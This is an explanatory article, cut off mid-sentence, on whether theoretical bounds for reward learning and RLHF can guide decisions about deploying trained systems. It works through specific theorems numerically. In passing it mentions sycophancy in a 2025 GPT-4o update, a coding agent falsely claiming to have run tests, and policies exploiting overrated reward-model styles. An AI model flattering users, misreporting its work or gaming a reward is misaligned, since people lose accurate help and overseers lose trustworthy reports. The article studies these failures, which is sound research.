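# Can formal reward-learning bounds inform decisions about deploying a trained system?

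## Feedback sources, reward models and the guarantees offered for them

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a measure of quality from people's judgments and then train a system to score well on it. Developers use it when nobody can write the measure down. For example, there is no formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became the standard way to turn a large language model into an assistant after OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022.

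The central results in the theory of reward learning are bounds, which are theorems that limit how far a trained system can fall short of the best possible one, given a certain amount of feedback and a list of assumptions. A bound would help someone decide whether to train on a new kind of feedback because, unlike a test, it is available before any system is trained. Researchers disagree about whether the existing bounds can inform that decision at all.

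### From judgments to a deployed system

A feedback source supplies the judgments on which developers train a reward. It can be people comparing answers, an AI model labelling them, or users clicking a thumbs-up. The process usually starts from a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describe much the same steps from there.

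Developers first collect judgments by giving a prompt to one or more models and asking an annotator which of two answers is better. This is far easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Training uses only the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice.

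Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They often build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with a small "head" that outputs a score. In the simplest version, the network converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers called features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model), and the score is a weighted sum of these. Training adjusts the network until preferred answers tend to outscore rejected ones.

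The third step is to optimize a policy, which is the system that produces the outputs. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more probable. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, developers also charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, its own version from before this step:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

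Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily a given difference is penalized. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising as the policy moves further from the reference policy, while the true reward rises for a time and then falls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) treats this pattern as one of the basic facts of the field.

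Developers usually review a system before deploying it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the parts of such a review: evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and trials with a small number of users. Its account of the decision to release an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 mentions no theorem. OpenAI had trained the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The evaluations generally looked good and the users in the trial liked the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Within days of the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward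 signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Getting from "A beat B" to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, a person picks A 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so a person picks A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap can also be estimated from the choices. If annotators choose A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. Fitting a reward model means doing this for all the comparisons at once, by looking for the scores that make the recorded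 choices most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate).

Zeng and colleagues trace the Bradley–Terry formula to older work on choice, including studies of how travellers pick a mode of transport. Suppose a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error, and picks the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice. On this account, people who disagree about a pair of answers share the same underlying reward and differ only in their random errors.

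That is a strong assumption with testable consequences. Reward gaps add, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. But Raheja and Pochhi point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide different comparisons. No assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. This kind of failure is called misspecification, where an assumed model of the reward, or of how people choose, does not match the facts.

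### The vocabulary of the bounds

Regret is how much less true reward a policy earns on average than the best policy, or than another policy specified in a theorem. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) calls regret against the best policy "sub-optimality". If the best policy averages 2.4 and the trained policy 2.1, the regret is 0.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the gap were 0.3 on every prompt, people would choose the best policy's answer over the trained policy's about 57% of the time.

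Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that is enough to bring error or regret below a chosen level with a chosen probability. Many bounds shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

Realizability is the assumption that the class of functions the developer is fitting contains the true reward or the optimal policy. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. If those features recorded only an answer's length and politeness, but people also cared whether it was true, no set of weights would give the true reward. More data would only bring the estimate closer to the best approximation those features allow.

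Here, a reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback of a given kind would determine it closely enough to determine the best policy. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so comparisons between those answers can never reveal the shift. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the same data equally well until one fixes the reward of some reference answer. This ambiguity is harmless because the best answer stays the best. A more serious problem arises if annotators see only a coding agent's final report. An agent that ran the tests and one that falsely claims to have run them would then get identical judgments, however many comparisons were collected.

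The coverage coefficient measures how well the training data represent a policy's outputs, with larger values meaning worse coverage. Definitions vary. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) divides the probability that one policy gives an output by the probability that another gives it, and averages this ratio over the first policy's outputs. The average is 1 if the two policies are identical. If the policy that generated the data used a certain style of answer 1% of the time, and the trained policy uses it half the time, the ratio is 50 for that style and about 0.5 for everything else, so the average over the trained policy's outputs is a little over 25.

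Raheja and Pochhi distinguish global coverage, where the coefficient stays under a limit for every possible policy, from partial coverage, a much weaker requirement that it do so only for the best policy. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) concludes that if a pool of data has no coverage of some feature direction that the best policy uses, no strategy for choosing what to label can recover that direction from labels alone.

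### Error, regret and recoverability

Reward-learning theorems guarantee different things, which are easy to confuse. Some bound the reward model's error, meaning the distance between the fitted reward and the true one. Others bound the regret of the resulting policy. A third group, on identifiability, establishes whether the true reward can be recovered at all.

A small error in a reward model does not imply a small regret for the policy that uses it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the maximum-likelihood reward approaches the true one as comparisons accumulate. They also give cases in which the policy that always picks the top-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. This can happen because the error guarantee weights each kind of answer by how often it occurred in the data, so an answer that annotators rarely saw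 can get the highest score by accident. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of answers that are thinly represented in the data, and with it they prove a bound on regret. A developer can therefore infer little about how a deployed system will perform from a proof that its reward model converges to the truth.

Knowing that a reward is recoverable does not tell a developer how much feedback is needed, which could be a thousand comparisons or a trillion. If the reward is not recoverable, some regret will remain no matter how much more feedback of the same kind the developer collects.

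### What would change the decision

A developer who is offered a new feedback source can keep the current feedback, add the new source, or switch to the new source entirely. A bound matters to this decision only if some possible value of it would change what the developer chooses. This could happen in three ways.

The bound could guarantee that regret is below a threshold. If the developer will tolerate a regret of 0.1 and a theorem guarantees at most 0.05, that settles the decision, provided the assumptions hold. A bound "of order $\sqrt{d/n}$", with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, can't be compared with a threshold, because it is multiplied by an unknown constant. Even a numerical bound may be too loose to be useful. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a guarantee that regret is at most 3 is called vacuous because it is true of every policy.

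Ranking the options is less demanding, since a constant common to both cancels. But two upper bounds alone are not enough to rank them, because the option with the larger bound may just have the looser proof. A matching lower bound helps because it shows that no method can do much better in the worst case.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which $M$ sources each judge the same $K$ comparisons, and $\omega$ caps the total amount by which any one source's preference probabilities depart from those of an ideal judge. Total regret then grows roughly as $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, and the paper's lower bound has the same form. If $K$ is 10,000 and constants are ignored, going from one source to four cuts the first term from 100 to 50. When $\omega$ is 10, this reduces the sum substantially, from 110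 to 60, but when $\omega$ is 1,000, the sum only drops from 1,100 to 1,050, so the three extra sources help very little. Shi and colleagues call this "actionable guidance" for the design of RLHF systems. A developer can use it that way with some idea of $\omega$, but $\omega$ is hard to estimate because nobody can consult the ideal judge.

Finally, a theorem could rule out an option by showing that no method can be relied on to succeed with it. For example, the same paper shows that if the mismatch may grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret per comparison shrinks towards zero. Using such a result requires good grounds for thinking that its condition holds, but does not require knowing any constants. Failures of identifiability can also rule out options, especially replacing one feedback source with another. A source that cannot distinguish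 two important kinds of output is unfit to be the only source, but it may still be worth adding to one that can.

Suppose a developer has a million human comparisons, a realistic number given that Meta collected over a million for *Llama 2* (2023). The developer is considering adding judgments decoded from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. People would read answers while wearing the electrodes, and a decoder would infer which answer each reader preferred, so nobody would have to stop and rate anything. The decoder would be trained on a smaller set of recordings labeled with stated preferences. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests using brain signals of value alongside explicit ratings. In *Cognitive Feedback* (2025), Harada and Oseki trained a small language model on preferences decoded from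 readers' EEG. *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is a public dataset of EEG recordings from 21 people as they compared answers.

People who have thought about such decisions would give the developer conflicting advice. Critics of the theory hold that current bounds offer nothing here, because their assumptions fail for deep networks and their values are vacuous. Its defenders can concede that the values are vacuous and still use the theorems to identify which quantities matter and which feedback sources cannot work. Those who trust tests would train a system with the new data, compare it with the old one and decide by the result. Advocates of conservative optimization would restrict how far the policy may move from the reference policy, or from well-covered outputs, to limit the damage a bad reward model can do. Proponents of safety cases would ask for a structured argument, with evidence, that the system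 is safe enough for a stated use. A theorem or test result would be one piece of support among several.

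## The case that present bounds say nothing about deep reward models

Some researchers who prove reward-learning bounds are as dissatisfied with them as the critics are. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, complain that existing bounds are "uncomputable", and "meaningless" when nobody knows how complex the class of possible reward functions is. That complexity is unknown for nearly every reward model in use, because developers build them from deep networks. The best-known theorem does give a number once a developer fills in a few quantities, so "uncomputable" is a little too strong, but doing the calculation makes the critics' case more convincing.

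### The linear theorem with numbers filled in

Zhu and colleagues write their weighted sum of known, fixed features as

$$r(x,y)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is the vector of $d$ features for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights. Feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so every reward lies between $-LB$ and $LB$. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that reward training for InstructGPT can also change the features, but they hold the features fixed to keep the analysis simple.

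Their Lemma 3.1 limits the error in the fitted weights $\hat\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}}$$

The number of comparisons is $n$, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure the developer accepts. $C$ is a universal constant, the same for every problem, but the paper gives no value for it. $\Sigma$ is a $d\times d$ matrix that summarizes how the features of the compared answers differed. The norm on the left uses it to weight errors, so an error counts heavily in directions where the compared answers often differed and not at all in directions where they never did. Adding $\lambda$ times the identity matrix $I$ gives every direction at least a little weight, and $\lambda$ can be 0 if the data already cover all directions. $\gamma$ describes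 how informative a comparison is in the worst case, and it shrinks exponentially as $LB$ grows.

Theorem 3.2 turns this into a bound on regret for a pessimistic policy. The developer considers every weight vector that lies within the lemma's distance of the fitted one, and picks the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. With the same probability,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v]\big\|$$

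The last factor is a coverage coefficient, where $\pi^*(x)$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts, and $v$ is a reference feature vector the developer chooses, such as the most common one in the data. The coefficient is small if the compared answers varied a lot in the direction from $v$ to the best answers.

Now take $d=4{,}096$, as in the Llama model, with a million comparisons and $\delta=0.05$. Set $\lambda$ to 0, and set both $C$ and the coverage coefficient to 1. The logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3, so the fraction under the root (leaving out $\gamma$) is 4,099 divided by 1,000,000, and its square root is 0.064. It remains to divide by $\gamma$:

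- With $LB=1$, $1/\gamma$ is 5.09 and the bound is about 0.33. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so the largest possible regret is 2.
- With $LB=5$, $1/\gamma$ is 150 and the bound is about 9.6. The largest possible regret is 10.

To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the developer would need about 11 million comparisons in the first case and 9 billion in the second.

The first result has some value, since at a gap of 0.33 people would choose the better answer only 58% of the time. But $LB=1$ is implausible for a general-purpose assistant, because rewards could then differ by at most 2, and people would choose the better answer at most 88% of the time. Annotators comparing a correct sum with an incorrect one will agree more often than that. With $LB=5$ the largest possible gap is 10, which allows them to agree almost always.

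Both results also seem too favorable to the theory. If every feature vector can have length $L$, two of them can differ by $2L$, so the exponents in the formula for $\gamma$ should contain $2LB$ instead of $LB$. Zhu and colleagues have $2LB$ in the corresponding place in their Theorem 4.2, which covers rankings that a developer splits into pairs. With $2LB$, the two bounds become 0.61 and 1,410, and the second is 141 times the value above which a bound is vacuous.

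A coverage coefficient of 1 is also optimistic. Suppose the compared answers varied equally in all 4,096 directions. Each direction would then have only a small share of the total variation, and if the average features of the best answers lay a distance $L$ from $v$, the coefficient would be at least 32. Even in the favorable case, the bound would then be about 10, against a maximum of 2. A coefficient near 1 requires data that vary mostly in the directions that matter. A developer can also replace the best policy in the theorem with a better-covered one, but the guarantee then applies only to regret against that policy.

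A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on $d$ and $n$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some features, every method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ is a cap on the coverage coefficient. They therefore describe their pessimistic method as optimal up to constant factors. However, $\gamma$ does not appear in the lower bound, so one of these "constant factors" is the 150 in the calculation above. The lower bound does not settle whether learning has to become so much harder as rewards spread out.

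### Why near-certain choices are expensive

The exponential factor comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which is steep when two answers are about equally good and almost flat when one is much better. If the reward gap rises from 0 to 1, the better answer's win rate rises from 50% to 73%, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to notice. If the gap rises from 5 to 6, the win rate only rises from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the number of times the worse answer wins in 1,000 comparisons falls from about seven to two or three.

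The developer has to infer rewards from choices, which divides any error in an estimated win rate by the slope of the curve relating reward differences to win rates. That slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. It is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.001 when 999 people out of 1,000 agree.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, isolate this effect in a quantity they call $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope anywhere in the range of possible reward gaps. Their theorem allows any increasing curve in place of Bradley–Terry's and any class of reward functions that contains the true one. Its bound on regret is proportional to $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$. Under Bradley–Terry, if the largest possible gap is $r_{\max}$, then

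$$\kappa = 2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}}$$

The number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$, so at large ranges each extra unit of reward range multiplies that number by about $e^2$, or 7.4. Zhan and colleagues restate the linear result of Zhu and colleagues with a sample size proportional to $e^{4LB}$, which also matches $\gamma$ with $2LB$ in the exponents.

One might object that this is too pessimistic, because the proof treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. Also, choosing between a right answer and a wrong one requires only a correct ranking of the two, not the exact size of the gap between their rewards.

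*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the group quoted at the start) argues that the problem affects existing algorithms and is not only a product of loose proofs. Many online methods, which collect new judgments during training, compare an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Once the current policy is decent, its answers win nearly every time. Excellent answers would too, so these comparisons reveal little about how to get from decent to excellent.

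The remedy is to keep changing the opponent. Training runs in intervals, and in each one the policy competes against the policy produced by the previous interval. To encourage exploration, earlier methods gave a bonus to answers whose reward might be high, while this algorithm gives a bonus to answers whose chance of beating the opponent might be high. This helps because of a lemma. If an answer's reward exceeds its opponent's by no more than 1, its reward falls short of the best answer's by at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in its chance of beating that opponent, where $R_{\max}$ is the width of the reward range. For a range of 10 the multiplier is 200, whereas $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The resulting sample complexity is polynomial in the reward range, which no earlier online method had achieved.

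This result answers part of the critics' case, since the exponential factor is evidently avoidable. But a developer who already has a million recorded comparisons can't use it, because it requires people to judge new answers throughout training, with the algorithm choosing what each answer is compared against. It also still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which people's choices are known to violate.

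*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gets better rates by including the KL penalty in the objective and measuring regret against the policy that maximizes this penalized objective. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\eta = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, that policy makes no answer more than $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does. This bound makes pessimism unnecessary, and the number of comparisons needed for a regret of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon$, rather than $1/\epsilon^2$ as in the linear theorem.

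Here too the rate looks better than the number. For recorded comparisons under Bradley–Terry, Wu and colleagues prove that it is enough to have

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\,C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(N_R/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is a coverage coefficient and $N_R$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which has to be finite. To get a finite class, take the 4,096-feature linear reward again and store each weight in 4 bits. Set the coverage coefficient to 1, its smallest possible value. For a regret of 0.1, the formula then gives about 14 million comparisons if $\eta$ is 1. If $\eta$ is 10, so that the penalty is a tenth as heavy, it gives 9 quadrillion. The exponential has moved from the reward range to the penalty.

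The assumption about rewards is also more restrictive than it looks, because if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then under the Bradley–Terry model no answer can be preferred to another more than about 73% of the time.

### Deep networks in place of linear rewards

The main reply to the critics is that the bounds no longer require a linear reward. The theorem by Zhan and colleagues already allows neural networks, as long as one of them computes the true reward exactly. It replaces the $d$ in the linear bound with a measure of how many meaningfully different functions the class contains. This measure is about $d$ for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors, but for networks the usual estimates grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of weights. With 7 billion weights and a million comparisons, the bound is about $\sqrt{7{,}000}$, or 84, before multiplying by $\kappa$ and the coverage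 coefficient. The theorem therefore covers deep networks, but its guarantee for one of this size is vacuous.

Zhu and colleagues also have a nonlinear version of their bound, but *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning* points out that it does not shrink to zero even with infinite data, because it contains a term for the curvature of the reward function that doesn't depend on $n$. Chen and colleagues remove this problem without limiting the complexity of the class, but they need the comparisons to be informative about every weight in the network. They express this requirement with a matrix built from the gradients of the reward gaps, which record how each gap would change if each weight changed a little. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is zero, they call their bound "empty".

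It is always zero when a network has more weights than there are comparisons. Each comparison adds one direction to the matrix, so in a model with 7 billion weights, a million comparisons can inform at most a million directions. The network in the paper's experiment had 84 weights and scored the movements of a simulated running robot. The experiment started with 100 comparisons and added 50 more, chosen either at random or by a method derived from the theory. Accuracy on the full set of 10,000 comparisons was 77% with the random additions and 96% with the chosen ones. The method of choosing data worked well, but the theorem behind it gives no useful bound for a large reward model.

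In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) assume that the true reward is smooth, and prove how closely a network of a given width and depth can approximate it. They don't need to assume that the reward is linear or that some network in the class computes it exactly.

Formally, the assumption is that the reward belongs to a Hölder class with smoothness $s$. For whole-number $s$, this roughly means that the reward has $s$ derivatives, all bounded by a fixed limit. Fractional values of $s$ interpolate between these cases. With $s=2$, for example, neither the reward nor its slope can change abruptly. A small change to the input then has a small and fairly predictable effect, so the network can learn something about nearby inputs from a comparison at one input.

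They also use a margin condition, which limits how often the best answer is nearly tied with a rival. For any rival answer, the share of prompts on which the best answer's win rate against it is within $t$ of 50% must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving $t$ halves this limit. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, halving $t$ divides it by 512, so near-ties are very rare. If $\alpha$ is 0, there is no such condition. Clear preferences help because a reward model can then be somewhat wrong about the size of a gap and still pick the right answer.

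Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\; n^{-\frac{s}{(d+2s)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the reward function. This $d$ does far more damage than the one in the linear theorem, because it sits in the exponent. Take a smoothness of 2 and no margin condition. If $d$ is 1,000, the exponent is −0.00066, and a million comparisons reduce the expression by less than 1% from its value at a single comparison. If $d$ is 10, they reduce it by about half.

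The table gives the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve the expression, still with a smoothness of 2.

| Input dimension | No margin condition | Strongest margin ($\alpha$ approaching 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 million | 128 |
| 20 | 69 billion | 4,096 |
| 50 | about $10^{24}$ | 134 million |
| 1,000 | about $10^{453}$ | about $10^{151}$ |

In the linear theorem, the factor is 4 in any dimension. The difference arises because smoothness lets us use the value at one point to estimate values only at nearby points, and in a high-dimensional space almost no two points are near each other.

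The answer therefore depends on which dimension is the right one. A reward model may receive thousands of numbers for each answer, but they aren't free to vary independently. If real prompts and answers lie on a surface that a few dozen coordinates could describe, that smaller count is the intrinsic dimension of the data, and a good theory might be able to use it in place of $d$. Zhu and colleagues write that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie on such a "low-dimensional manifold", but they offer this as intuition for pessimism and report no measurement. Luo and colleagues don't report one for a real reward model either, and there seems to be no published figure that a developer could use. A rough guess isn't enough because, as the table shows, going from 10 to 20 can turn a demanding requirement into an impossible one.

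Measuring the intrinsic dimension of the prompts would not be enough, because Luo and colleagues assume that the prompts have a probability density over the whole $d$-dimensional space. This rules out data confined to a lower-dimensional surface, so replacing $d$ with the intrinsic dimension would require a new proof. Such proofs exist for ordinary regression and for transformers, the type of network behind language models, and Luo and colleagues cite some of them. Someone could probably extend them to comparisons.

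A low dimension would help more directly in the linear case. If the 4,096 features varied in only 50 directions, the first bound above would fall from 0.33 to 0.04. But the developer would have to find those directions without letting reward training change the features.

The constants that the rate leaves out also loosen the bound. Luo and colleagues print most of theirs, which is unusual in this literature. These include $d$ raised to the power $s+1$ (for whole-number $s$) and the square of $\log n$. With $d=1{,}000$, a smoothness of 2, no margin condition and a million comparisons, the printed multiplier is about 25,000 even if every unspecified constant is 1. With $d=10$, the multiplier is about 250 and the bound is roughly 130, which is still vacuous for any plausible range of rewards.

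For small datasets, the bound gets worse as data accumulate, because $(\log n)^2$ grows faster than the power of $n$ falls. With no margin condition, the bound starts to improve only at about 1.2 million comparisons when $d=10$, and at around $10^{436}$ when $d=1{,}000$. The exponential factor from the previous section also appears in one of the remaining constants, which again depends on how flat the choice curve becomes at the largest reward gap.

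The theorem is also hard to apply to text. Luo and colleagues assume a finite set of possible answers and require enough comparisons to link them all, but most possible answers to a prompt will never appear in any dataset. The margin condition fits open-ended writing poorly, because the best answer has many paraphrases that are almost exactly as good, and people who compare it with one of them will split close to 50–50. The condition suits questions with a single correct answer better, but people's choices on those questions are nearly certain, which widens the reward range.

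Luo and colleagues ran their experiments under the conditions most favorable to the theory. They used 10 inputs, two possible answers and a reward function built from sine waves, and trained networks of many sizes on about 16,000 simulated comparisons. As the networks grew, regret fell and then rose, as the theory predicts, though a wide range of sizes did nearly equally well. Regret also increased when they replaced some labels with nearly random ones. These results support the theory's account of what makes reward learning hard, but they don't suggest that its bounds are close to the regret of a real system.

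### Bounds that are not vacuous

Theory can produce useful numbers for large networks, and a different line of work has done so for language models. That work studies generalization, which is how well a model performs on new data compared with its training data.

The oldest difficulty here is that a large network could in principle memorize its training data, so a bound has to charge it for its flexibility. PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") do this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over models that the researcher writes down before seeing the data. The charge grows with the KL divergence between the models that training produces and this prior. Compression bounds are a special case in which the prior favors models with short descriptions. In a simple version, if a model takes $b$ bits to write down, then with probability at least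 $1-\delta$

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The examples must be independent, and the researcher has to choose the method of describing the model before seeing them. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes 112 billion bits to describe. With a million examples, the bound adds 197 to the error rate measured on those examples, which makes it useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

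Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got around this by training models that compress extremely well. They restricted training to a small family of changes to the weights and stored the result in few bits, which produced the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained large language models, including some with nearly a billion parameters. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens (words or pieces of words) as data instead of whole documents. Because there are many more tokens than documents, the models no longer had to be so small when compressed, and the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

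These results bound the error in predicting the next token of text from the same source as the training text. The same reasoning applies to a reward model. Suppose a developer keeps a pretrained language model fixed and trains only a linear head with 4,096 weights, each stored in 4 bits, for a total of 16,384 bits. With a million independent comparisons not used in pretraining, and $\delta=0.05$, the bound adds 0.075 to the training error rate. If the reward model disagrees with annotators on 28% of the training comparisons, it will disagree with them on at most about 36% of new ones. This bound assumes neither Bradley–Terry nor realizability, and it contains no unknown constant.

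The compression bound is only modestly useful to the developer, though. A developer who sets aside 10,000 comparisons and checks the finished reward model on them gets the same kind of guarantee with a margin of 0.012 instead of 0.075. The compression bound doesn't require setting data aside, but a developer with a million comparisons can easily do so.

Neither guarantee limits regret after optimization. Both cover new comparisons that arise in the same way as the old ones, but optimization changes what the policy produces. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates one style of answer, such as a confident tone with invented references, and this style makes up 1% of the answers in the data. The style then appears in only about 2% of the comparisons, so getting all of them wrong would raise the reward model's overall error rate by at most two percentage points. A policy that maximizes the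 score would use the style on every prompt. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible for policies that simply pick the top-scoring answer.

An error rate also doesn't measure the size of mistakes. Ranking two nearly equal answers in the wrong order counts the same as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one, although only the second mistake lowers true reward by much.

To extend a bound on the reward model's error rate to the optimized policy, one can multiply the bound by the largest factor by which any kind of comparison has become more common. If that factor is 50, the 36% bound becomes 1,800%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

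## The case that the theory guides decisions without its numbers

The theorems can be useful even if every calculation in the previous section is right. A developer who learns from a vacuous bound that regret depends on coverage knows to measure coverage. If a proof shows that a method fails however much data it gets, the developer can use that result without computing a number.

Zhu and colleagues provide a small example of such guidance. Annotators often rank several answers at once, and OpenAI split these rankings into pairs to fit InstructGPT's reward model. If people rank answers according to an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, both this method and one that fits whole rankings converge on the true reward. But Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting whole rankings gives less variable estimates in large samples. A developer who has rankings can use this result to choose between the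 methods without knowing any of the theory's constants.

Many of the theorems about what feedback cannot reveal come from Joar Skalse and his collaborators. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward from what people do instead of from their judgments of outputs, and aims to establish "whether and when" such methods can recover what a person really wants. Someone with this outlook would ask whether unlimited data from a new feedback source would lead to a good policy and, if not, which errors would remain.

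### A failure that more comparisons do not fix

Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.9 that a policy which always picks the top-scoring answer can have an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size. Their example has one prompt and four possible answers. As an illustration, the first feature could record whether an answer contains invented references, with a true weight of −1, and the second whether it is polite, with a true weight of 0.1.

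| Answer | Invented references | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between answers 1 and 2. Both contain invented references, so these comparisons only show what politeness is worth. The remaining comparison is between answers 2 and 3, and it is the only evidence about invented references. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks the worse answer in that comparison 27% of the time. The fitted reward then treats invented references as a good thing, answer 1 outscores answer 4, and the greedy policy loses 1.0. As $n$ grows, the average regret settles at about 0.27, so the 0.1 in the theorem is conservative. (Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for every $n$ above 1, but their printed proof deals with $n$ above 500.)

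The pessimistic policy avoids this by subtracting a large allowance from the scores of answers 1 and 2, which depend on a weight estimated from a single comparison, and only a small one from the score of answer 4. Its regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Answer 4 appears in no comparison, but the data still cover it because it differs from answer 3 only in politeness, which the other $n-1$ comparisons measured. Someone who checked coverage by counting how often each answer occurs would therefore misjudge which answers the reward model can score reliably.

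The example also shows which data are worth collecting. Another million comparisons of answers 1 and 2 would not fix the greedy policy's failure. Increasing the comparisons of answers 2 and 3 from one to 25 would cut the chance that the worse answer wins a majority from 27% to less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs of answers whose difference in features the existing data cover least. A few hundred judgments on rare kinds of answers could therefore be more useful than ten million on familiar ones.

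### Safe and unsafe data distributions

Theorem 3.9 is about one contrived problem. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask how common such failures could be. They define what it means for a data distribution $D$, from which developers draw the prompts and answers that train the reward model, to be safe. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\hat R$ the reward model. The developer chooses an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$. Then $D$ is safe if every reward model with

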